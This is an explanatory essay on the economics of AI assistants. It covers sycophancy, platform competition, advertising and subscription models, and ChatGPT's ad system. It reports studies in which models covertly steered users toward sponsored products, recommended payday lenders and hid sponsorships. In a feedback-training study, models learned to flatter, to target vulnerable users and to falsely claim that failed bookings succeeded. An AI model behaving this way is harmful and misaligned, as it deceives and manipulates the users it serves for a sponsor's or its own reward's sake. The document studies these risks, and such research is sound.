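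Users might instead accept advice but discount it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a small model of an assistant that shades its advice towards what each user already thinks. Users who correctly anticipate the average shading subtract it, so their choices are undistorted on average. Naive users underestimate the shading and mistake part of it for evidence. If an assistant shades its advice more than people expect, even careful users mistake the excess for evidence.

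Cheng and Reshidi reach a less comforting conclusion. In their model, a company advertises how well its AI does on a showcase task, such as graduate-level mathematics, and a user then asks about something else, such as tax. The AI may be weaker there, but the company wants it to look as reliable as advertised. The user knows how the company has designed the AI to turn its assessment into an answer, but not how good the AI is at tax. Well-informed advisers tend to give bolder answers, because their strong evidence lets them rely less on what everyone already believed. A weak AI can therefore look better by exaggerating. If the user checks all answers equally often, more checking reduces the exaggeration, but some exaggeration remains the company's best policy.

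Most people probably check an answer when it surprises them and accept it when it matches what they thought. This gives the company a reason to keep answers close to the user's existing view, where users are less likely to check them. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, the chance of a check rises from zero for a completely expected answer towards one in four for a very surprising one. The AI's best policy is then to be sycophantic in about 85 per cent of cases, even though the model includes no direct reward for agreement.

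The model is a limited guide to profit because it treats users' checking habits as fixed and assumes that looking reliable is what keeps customers. But it suggests that awareness is not enough to make honesty the best policy. It also complicates the speed-of-discovery condition, because extra checking helps less if people check only the answers they dislike.

Some users are wary and others are trusting. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that serves both fully rational users and naive ones who think ads are more informative than they are. In this model, naive users fare worse when the platform earns its money from advertising than when it charges a subscription.

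### If there is more than one platform

Acemoglu and colleagues left competition between platforms for later work. In *A model of behavioral manipulation*, the summary of their research published by the Brookings Institution, they wrote that it was unclear whether competing platforms would manipulate users less than a single platform would.

*When Competition Deceives*, a more recent preprint, suggests that the answer again depends on how long deception lasts. It describes two platforms that can each act honestly or use manipulation to raise their perceived quality. The rivals race to out-manipulate each other if the effect fades slowly, but competition moves them towards efficiency if it fades fast. Adding a second company therefore strengthens the tendency that users' speed in discovering deception has already created.

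Some users may never learn, however. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive Platform Design*, study a dominant social media platform and a smaller rival, which both choose how much harmful but engaging content to show. Rational users take the harm into account when they pick a platform, and naive users do not. If few users are rational, competition leaves users no better off than a monopoly would. If the dominant platform has a large enough advantage, competition helps when most users are rational but hurts when the share is middling. In the middling case, the dominant platform finds it too expensive to keep the rational users, lets most of them go, and exploits the naive ones who remain. (Hidden costs can survive competition for related reasons.)

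Each user also has more to learn when there are more platforms. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), each user has an AI agent that compares offers from several platforms. The platforms can exaggerate, and the agent learns the truth only about the item the user consumes. If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims that its item is perfect and the agent does no better than choosing at random. If it keeps records, it can correct for exaggeration, but it needs a separate record for each platform, so the experience it needs to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

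Early on, the user can lose badly. Suppose that a user's old platform offers items worth 0.5, one new platform offers items worth 1, eight others offer worthless items, and all ten claim to be perfect. Zheng and colleagues' formula implies that the user averages at most 0.3 over the first five choices, less than the 0.5 from staying with the old platform. In their simulations, users were behind after 64 rounds but slightly ahead after 4,096, by 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about a third of them still lost. In a second set of simulations, based on Amazon product data, the average result was indistinguishable from zero. A bigger market can hurt slow learners even when no single seller controls the range, because their experience is spread across more sellers.

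Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They consider a user who can choose among several AI systems, each with its own bias, such as a doctor whose diagnostic assistants each favour a different drug company's products. If the user's interests are close to a weighted average of the systems' interests, as they are when the drug companies' biases cancel out, competition can serve the user almost as well as a perfectly unbiased system would. In one version of this result, the user evaluates every system beforehand and then uses only the best. A hospital could do this with its past cases, but someone who wants advice on a marriage would find it much harder, because they would need to know already which advice was good.

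### If users can learn from other people

In the original model, users learn only from products they buy themselves. In practice, they also learn from reviews, friends, published tests and sometimes journalists who expose misconduct, all of which helps them learn faster. In their summary, Acemoglu and colleagues treat quick learning by users as equivalent to short-lived gloss, so good outside information should push a platform towards helping users.

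Shared records could matter most where products are alike. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) reports simulations in which shopping agents, AI systems that search and buy on a person's behalf, choose among platforms with different styles of description. In a version with no reputation records, when platforms submitted the same item with different descriptions, the exaggerated description won about 80 per cent of the time.

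But outside information also has gaps. In the 2023 version of their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues point out that users learn less from reviews than the platform does, because users see a summary of past scores. Personal advice is even harder to review. A tester who asks an assistant about loans may get an excellent answer, while a user who has mentioned being anxious about money gets a different one. To find a weakness that affects only some users, a reviewer would need many conversations with similar people, which the company has and outsiders usually don't.

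## How the source of revenue changes what an assistant is paid to do

Who pays a company, and for what, determines whether it can profit from bad advice that nobody notices. If lenders pay an assistant's maker a fee for every borrower, the maker earns more when users borrow, whereas a maker that charges a fixed monthly fee earns the same whether or not they borrow.

AI companies can earn money in five main ways, and many combine several of them.

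| Source of revenue | What brings in money | When this conflicts with the user's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscription | The user signs up, upgrades or renews | The user would be better off cancelling |
| Business contract | An employer, shop or software firm renews or uses more | The business wants something from the user that the user wouldn't choose |
| Display advertising | The user sees an ad or clicks on it | The ad distracts, or the chat runs on longer than the user needs |
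| Sales commission | The user buys something through the assistant | The user would do better to buy something else, or nothing |
| Paid influence on the answer | The user acts on advice that a sponsor has shaped | Unsponsored advice would have favoured something else |

A subscription comes closest to rewarding usefulness, because no single answer changes what the company earns. But people also renew out of inertia, and the most profitable subscribers are those who hardly ever use the assistant, since every reply costs the company money to compute. A flat fee therefore gives the company some reason to discourage heavy use, which it would have reason to encourage if it relied on advertising. The company can also gain by making the free version frustrating enough that people upgrade.

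When a business buys an assistant, the person using it is often not the one paying for it. An employer that buys a coding assistant wants code that works, and so do its programmers. But an airline that uses a model to handle complaints may want to pay fewer refunds, which is not what the passenger wants. The model's maker earns nothing directly from a refused claim, but it benefits if the airline is satisfied and renews its contract.

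Whether commission gives an assistant's maker a reason to steer users towards expensive products depends on the rates. If a shop pays 5 per cent on a $600 laptop and 10 per cent on a $400 one, the maker earns $30 from the first and $40 from the second. The conflict of interest is more consistent over whether the user should buy at all, because the maker earns nothing if the user keeps the old laptop.

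Paid influence on the answer is the hardest of the five to observe. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context. do(π) means that the company has intervened in how the model produces its answer, and do(∅) means that it hasn't. If an assistant would recommend a certain running shoe to a certain kind of user in 10 per cent of replies, and a sponsorship deal raises this to 30 per cent, the influence is 20 percentage points. The company can calculate this by running the model with and without the intervention, but the user can't, because they see only one reply.

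Qiu and Mei sort such influence into four tiers. An assistant can name a particular product, frame a whole category favourably (for example, by describing running as a sport that calls for special shoes), steer the user towards an action such as opening a shop's app, or slowly change what the user likes. Each tier is harder to detect than the one before, since only a product mention leaves a brand name in the text. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that auctioned places inside the generated text. Many academic proposals describe such auctions, including some for single words or parts of words.

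### ChatGPT's ads and the positions of its rivals

In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites that remark alongside internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI announced its first ad tests in January 2026.

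OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which OpenAI published on 31 August, put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief said the rate had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday shopping peak, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes's *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate probably overstates revenue in a normal month because it includes a shopping holiday.

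According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), an online guide for marketers, logged-in adults see the ads on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on more expensive plans. Each ad appears as a labelled card below the answer. OpenAI chooses the ad based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, the user's earlier chats and interests.

*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes how the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads with a similar meaning. A language model trained for the job also reads the chat and suggests candidates. The eligible ads then enter what OpenAI's help page for advertisers calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a typical auction of this type,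 each bid is multiplied by the ad's relevance score, so a $5 bid with a score of 0.4 (total 2.0) loses to a $3 bid with a score of 0.9 (total 2.7). The winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, here about $2.22. The weighting gives users some protection, since an advertiser with an irrelevant ad has to pay much more to appear.

OpenAI states that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. If so, the separation removes the most direct conflict of interest, in which the same model gives the advice and does the selling. Weaker conflicts remain, because the company that sells the ads also trains the model, and longer chats on commercial subjects give it more chances to show ads, even if the model has no information about which ads will appear. Outsiders also cannot check the separation from a chat window. *Could ChatGPT Convince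 You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) noted that many users already believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI may therefore lose some trust over a practice it says it avoids, though the users' belief is not evidence that the placements exist.

Qiu and Mei compared the official positions of other companies as of May 2026. Google places ads above and below AI Overviews (the AI summaries on its search pages), and in some markets inside them. It draws these ads from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers, with a sentence explaining how the ad relates to the conversation.

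Meta has not announced paid placements in its assistant's replies, but it says it may use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and ads they see on its other platforms. A chat without ads can therefore still earn Meta money if the user reveals something personal, such as a new baby or a sore knee. This creates a conflict over disclosure, because Meta gains from these details even when the assistant doesn't need them to answer.

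Anthropic says Claude will stay ad-free, with no advertiser influence on its responses and no product placements that users haven't asked for. Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing ads in 2024 but has since given them up, according to *LLM Ads Explained*. It still lets people buy products through its service, and says advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products. These promises reflect the companies' present plans and the other revenue they can count on, and they could change, as Altman's view did over about two years.

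### What happened when assistants tried to sell

The book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* gives the clearest measurement so far of how much a company would gain by letting sponsors influence an assistant's conversations. The researchers recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers, who each chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books with an average price of $7.40. A random fifth of the books on display were sponsored, and readers knew this in only one version of the experiment.

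Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five AI models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the "placement" version, sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. In the "persuasion" version, the model was told to persuade people to choose them. One variant added a warning with a "Sponsored" label, and another added an instruction to hide the persuasion.

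| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

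Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself. The rate more than doubled when the models were told to persuade, with no significant difference among the five models. Labels lowered the rate by less than six percentage points, which could be chance. Hiding the intent to persuade reduced the sales pitch's success by about a third, but the model still did far better than placement alone.

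The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3 per cent of participants reported any bias under open persuasion, and 14.6 per cent when the model hid its intent. Those who did usually named the right books.

The models relied heavily on making the alternatives look worse. They praised sponsored books and tailored the pitch to the reader, but the techniques that best predicted that a reader would choose a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. The models rarely made things up outright. Making the other books look worse comes close to the definition of manipulation used here, since the model warned people off a book only because it wasn't sponsored, and few of them could tell.

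It is less clear that the participants were worse off. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept their book when first offered $1 in cash instead, with no significant difference between the versions. By this measure, people who had been given a sales pitch valued their choice about as much as people who had searched for themselves.

After the researchers revealed which books had been promoted, the share of people who kept theirs fell by about five points in the persuasion versions. The researchers call this modest, but it is a net loss of about one in seven of the roughly 35 per cent who had kept the book at first. Some people may have changed their minds because they were annoyed at the deception rather than disappointed in the book. The share also fell by 3.2 points after neutral chat placement, where no model had argued for anything, which suggests that annoyance plays a part.

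The design also limits what can be concluded about markets. The models persuaded because the researchers told them to, so the experiment measures how much a company could influence choices if it tried, not what companies do. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so a sponsored book suited the reader as well, on average, as any other on the screen, and being steered to it did little harm. In a real market, a publisher might pay most for books that fit the reader, which would make the steering harmless or even helpful, or for books that sell badly on their merits. The stakes were also low, since a disappointing novel does far less damage than a bad loan. The experiment shows that paid influence on the answer can move a large share of choices with few people noticing, but it doesn't show harm or how much sponsors would pay.

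### How models behave when a sponsor pays less openly

Companies might not need to order their models to sell. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when their instructions mention a sponsor but leave them some room to decide. In the first test, a model helps a customer book a flight and can choose between a sponsored flight and one that costs just over half as much.

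Most of the 23 models often recommended the expensive, sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 per cent of the time. Models generally recommended it less often to customers whose details suggested that they were poor. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to these customers and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 27 per cent of the time, but eight models did so in more than half of cases. When models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate fell by 9 percentage points for poorer customers and rose by 17.5 for richer ones.

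Wu and colleagues then varied the commission and the customer's wealth to find out what drove the choice. They fitted an equation to each model's answers:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γ·r·c₁

The sponsored flight costs c₁ and the other c₀, the customer's total wealth is w, and the company receives a share r of the sponsored price. A high α means the model favours the sponsor regardless of these amounts, a high β means it is less likely to recommend the sponsored flight when the extra cost is large for this customer, and a high γ means it responds to how much the company earns. Most models had a fairly high α and some positive β, but responded inconsistently to the commission. To maximise this revenue, a company would have to train or instruct its model further.

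Explicit instructions worked on most models. When told to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90 per cent of the time. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 became much less likely to recommend it whichever side it was told to favour.

In other tests, the ranking of the models changed. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, it brought up the sponsored flight in 94 per cent of cases where a customer had asked for a particular flight from an unsponsored airline. None of the models lied about prices or flight times, but when they brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to mention the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it almost never disclosed the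 sponsorship.

Every model solved a mathematics problem when asked for help with it. Grok 4.1 Fast then advertised the sponsored study service in 47 per cent of replies and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25 per cent, while GPT-5.1 never did. In the last test, a person in financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions encouraged the model to promote a payday lender if that was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted the lender in at most 1 per cent of cases. Every other model tested did so in at least 60 per cent, including Gemini 3 Pro, which had treated poor airline customers well. A model's good behaviour in one kind of conflict is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

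The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The tests also put the sponsor in the model's instructions, which OpenAI says it does not do in ChatGPT. The tests are therefore more relevant to a travel site or shop that pays to use a model and writes its own instructions.

Users can sometimes undo the effect easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that asking for a comparison table, in a request of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one), removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them, except when the products were harmful, such as predatory loans. The table puts the two prices side by side, but users who need money urgently may not think to ask for one, and users who don't suspect a bias have no reason to.

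### Advertising against subscription

Even if ads create conflicts that subscriptions mostly avoid, charging everyone would exclude people who can't or won't pay. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single AI company that sets quality, advertising and prices together. In that model, whether users would be better off if everyone paid depends on which users are considered.

Each user has a type θ between 0 and 1, which measures how much they value quality. The company knows how types are distributed but not each user's type. It offers a menu of plans, each with a quality q, an advertising intensity α from 0 (no ads) to 1, and a price T. Each increase in quality takes more computing than the last. Ads reduce the quality the user experiences, g(q, α), either because sponsorship makes the advice less useful or because people trust the assistant with less information. But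 ads also earn money, and they earn more when the service is better.

The company's difficulty is that a good cheap plan tempts people away from the expensive one. Economists capture this with a user's "virtual value", which is what quality is worth to the user minus what serving them costs the company in lower prices elsewhere:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of users with a type below θ, and f(θ) is the density of users at that type. If types are spread evenly, the expression equals 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. A company funded only by subscriptions then offers nothing useful to the lower half of users, even though all of them would benefit from the service.

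For example, suppose that 100 keen users would pay $20 a month for a full service and 100 casual users would pay $4 for a basic one, which costs $2 per user to run. Selling the basic plan to the casual users earns a profit of $200. But the keen users value the basic plan at $10, so they would gain $6 by buying it at $4. To keep them on the full plan, the company has to cut that plan's price to $14, which loses $600. The company therefore earns more by not offering the basic plan, which leaves the casual users without a service.

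Now suppose the basic plan is free and ads bring in $7 a month from each casual user, or $5 after costs. The ads irritate the keen users, who value this plan at just $4, so the company has to cut the price of the full plan only to $16. The cut costs it $400, but it earns $500 from the casual users, so serving them is now profitable. Ji and colleagues call this effect "ad-funded quality democratization".

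Some users can lose if companies also put ads into plans that people already pay for. Suppose that a premium user values the top plan at $30 and a middle plan at $18, and the middle plan costs $10. That user would gain $8 from the middle plan, so the company can charge at most $22 for the top one. If ads cut the value of the middle plan to $14 and its price falls to $8, the gain shrinks to $6, and the company can raise the top price to $24. The premium user then pays $2 more for the same ad-free service. In the full model, when partly ad-funded and ad-free plans coexist, some users of fully ad-funded plans gain, while users of the other two kinds of plan lose.

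Ji and colleagues conclude from this that limiting advertising can sometimes serve users better than either banning it or leaving it unlimited. A moderate limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, which also forces down the price of the premium plan. A ban, however, removes the revenue that made casual users worth serving.

The model applies more to irritation than to manipulation, because its users know how much ads worsen each plan and choose accordingly. If they didn't notice the damage, as most of the book buyers didn't notice the sales pitch, they would overvalue the advertised plan, and its apparent benefit to them would shrink or disappear. The model also leaves out competing companies and assumes that better service makes ads more valuable. ChatGPT's figures also suggest that ads currently pay for only a cheap service. Ad revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, spread over more than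 a billion weekly users, is less than 25 cents a month each, though the amount is higher for those who see ads.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, look at the same choice one question at a time. Each time a non-paying user asks something, the company can attach an ad to the answer or leave it out. An ad earns money now but makes the user less likely to return, while ad-free answers build up a habit that may end in a subscription. The best policy is to show the ad only if

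immediate ad revenue > expected loss of future revenue from this user.

In simulations, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and removing the ads later did not win back what they had lost. The case for showing fewer ads was stronger when there were rival assistants, because annoyed users could switch to them.

These results depend on the assumption that ads drive people away. Pandora's listeners did leave, but slowly and in small numbers. Zhang and colleagues also find that the less sensitive users are to ads, the more often the company should show them. Paid influence inside an answer doesn't annoy users who don't notice it, so the expected loss on the right-hand side is close to zero until somebody exposes it. This is troubling because a company that limits visible ads for fear of losing users would, by the same reasoning, go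 ahead with hidden ones unless the risk of exposure is large.

### Do weak returns push companies towards more persuasive ads?

A company that earns enough from labelled cards has little reason to risk anything more intrusive, so it matters how well the cards work. *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI announced its first $1 billion rate, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads. These complaints are anecdotal, and agencies with good results may not have posted about them.

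OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. On its help page, OpenAI suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. In its August announcement, it cites an online retailer that made $3 in sales for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. At $4 a click, that is $12 in sales per click. A retailer that keeps 30 per cent of the price after paying for the goods would make $3.60 and lose 40 cents on each click. It would need a margin of one third to break even. Repeat purchases by new customers could improve the result, but some buyers may have found the shop without the ad, so the ads may have added less than $12 in sales per click. The result is decent but unremarkable for an example that OpenAI chose to publicise.

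The sums per user are small as well. If every advertiser paid $4 a click, $3 billion a year would be 750 million clicks, or less than one per weekly user per year. The real number may be higher, because an auction usually charges less than the maximum bid, or lower, because some advertisers pay for views. Axios (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion in 2030 from 2.75 billion weekly users. At the same price, that would take about nine clicks per user per year. Axios also reported that WPP Media, an advertising group, expects the whole world to spend that amount on generative AI ads in 2030. To earn that much, OpenAI would need many more ads, much higher prices or much more effective ads.

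The way advertisers pay adds to this pressure. At first they paid for views, even if nobody clicked. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced payment by click in May, under which an ad that nobody clicks earns OpenAI nothing. By August most campaigns used click bidding or bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales. Campaigns aimed at sales can also be billed by the click, but they train the system to find people who are likely to buy, so display advertising starts to resemble commission.

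In the book experiment, active persuasion led participants to choose sponsored books 2.3 times as often as placement in a chat did, which suggests how much a more persuasive format could be worth. ChatGPT would be unlikely to see as large an increase, because the participants had come to pick a book and had to choose one. But even a much smaller increase would be valuable at ChatGPT's scale.

Users would probably object to the crudest changes. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 judgements on where an ad should go in an AI's answer, using 258 conversations. The easier an ad was to notice, the less people tended to like the answer as a whole. When ads were labelled, people preferred them nearer the end, which is where ChatGPT puts them. This gives a company that labels its ads a reason to put them there. But removing the label would make people more tolerant of ads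 in the middle of the answer, so companies also have a reason to disguise them.

So far, though, OpenAI has found other ways to grow. Its ad revenue rose from an annual rate of $100 million in the spring to $3 billion in early December while it kept to its stated separation. Much of the growth came from adding advertisers and countries. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, and the number of countries from 63 in September to 83, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Matching ads to conversations better can also raise returns, and users may welcome it. Neither expansion nor better matching requires the assistant to argue for a sponsor.

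But once ads run in nearly every country, revenue can grow only if the number of users rises or each user brings in more. The projections for 2030 rely heavily on users bringing in more. They imply about $36 a year per weekly user, compared with less than $3 now. OpenAI has said it will explore ways for businesses to interact with people "in more native ways" in ChatGPT. This could be as harmless as a button that opens a chat clearly marked as being with a shop, but it could also put sponsored content closer to the answer, where the book experiment found most of the persuasive power.

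## How approval ratings and return visits shape a model

An assistant can gradually become manipulative even when no sponsor pays for manipulation. Companies measure whether users like an assistant's replies and whether those users return. A company can train a model on users' ratings, which changes what the model tends to write. It can also A/B test several finished versions and release the one that scores best. If flattery earns better ratings or more visits, both practices will tend to increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

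### Training on ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. After a model has learned from a large body of text, engineers train it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to many prompts, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

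Companies can learn what users like from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a reply. They can also ask people to choose the better of two replies, and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. The preference model can then score new replies without anyone reading them.

Whether training rewards flattery depends largely on how heavily the company weights approval against other signals. Suppose someone shows an assistant a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the company adds half the approval score to the quality score, the honest reply scores higher, at 1.10 to 1.05. If it adds the whole approval score, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.5 to 1.4. An engineer who raised the weight this way to make the assistant more pleasant would unintentionally make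 flattery the better strategy. Because training adjusts the model over many prompts, a small difference in score can produce a large change in behaviour.

### Choosing which version to release

An A/B test determines which of several models the public gets, though it doesn't alter any of them. OpenAI compares versions by users' ratings, by their choices between two replies shown side by side, and by how much they use each version. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

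A company that selects for retention, the share of users who come back, will favour whatever behaviour brings them back. That should include better answers, but it might also include flattery, a question at the end of each reply that invites another message, or a confident guess when "I don't know" could send the user to a rival.

Each release decision gives little information. Choosing between two versions gives one bit, a single yes or no, and choosing among four gives two bits. A training program, by contrast, can use ratings to learn which of many thousands of replies people liked. An A/B test therefore shapes a model only weakly, but the effects accumulate because each new version builds on the last winner.

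For example, suppose a company updates its model five times a year and chooses each update from four candidates. The candidates vary at random in how flattering they are and, independently, in how useful they are, and both qualities attract return visits equally. If the company always releases the candidate with the most return visits, its choices over the year contain only ten bits of information. Yet flattery and usefulness will each rise, on average, by about 3.6 times the typical difference between a candidate and the version it replaces. If the company chose at random, the average change would be zero.

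Real updates aren't random, since engineers aim for particular improvements and can reject a version for other reasons. But an update to a language model often has unplanned side effects, and the test selects among those too. The company in the example might not notice, because its product really has become more useful and usage has gone up.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Barnes predicted in 2021 that training on customer feedback would produce models that tell people what they want to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), and it went well beyond flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and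 worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

They tried this in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Help with a booking, using a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
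| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then assumed, more realistically, that only some users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful urge. Even when these users were just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background notes on these users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise, but the result also held without that description.

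This kind of targeting would be hard to detect in an A/B test. If harmful replies raised approval from 50 to 100 per cent among 2 per cent of users, and approval among the rest stayed the same, overall approval would rise by one percentage point. The company would see a small improvement and no sign of a problem.

Safeguards only partly worked. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often steered users away from making one. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. Training on harmful feedback often left scores for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and made no difference to them in the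 2 per cent case.

The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would do so. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, and they call the setting with risky advice unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They did not test the approach on people, partly for ethical reasons.

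### What people reward

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to sycophantic AI. They first found that 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took their side 51 per cent of the time.

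Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Those who talked to the approving model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair fell by 21 to 28 per cent. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

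Participants nevertheless preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, generally trusted the source more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions (13 per cent more likely in the experiment on real conflicts). Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

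Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it drives engagement even though it causes harm. Their experiments support a narrower claim, since they measured what people said they would do after one exchange, not whether they came back. They also compared approving replies with disapproving ones, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. In the live conversations, the approving model endorsed users about as often as ordinary assistants do. The results therefore suggest that a company might lose approval by making its assistant much more critical, but not that it would gain approval by making the assistant even more flattering.

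Two other experiments included an ordinary assistant for comparison. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no added instruction and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. They first measured how often the model answered accurately when a simulated user kept pressing it to change its mind. Its answers were accurate 81.9 per cent of the time with the accuracy instruction, 59.6 per cent with no added instruction and 8.7 per cent with the strong sycophancy instruction.

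They then assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between the versions.

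*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides the strongest evidence against a demand for ever more flattery. In its experiment, about 1,500 people made decisions on matters such as investing, sharing money and forecasting share prices. They stated which way they were leaning and, in most cases, then talked to an AI model. In ordinary conversations, 62 per cent of the considerations the model raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 per cent in a more sycophantic version. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again. This last difference could easily be chance, but the choice had real consequences for some participants, unlike the intentions that Cheng and colleagues recorded.

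Ordinary sycophancy did surprisingly little damage in this experiment. After talking to the ordinary assistant, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar decisions than people who had no conversation, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They were also more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The extra sycophancy wiped out most of the convergence in decisions. Even a flattering adviser can pass on useful information, so sycophancy doesn't always leave users worse off than having no assistant.

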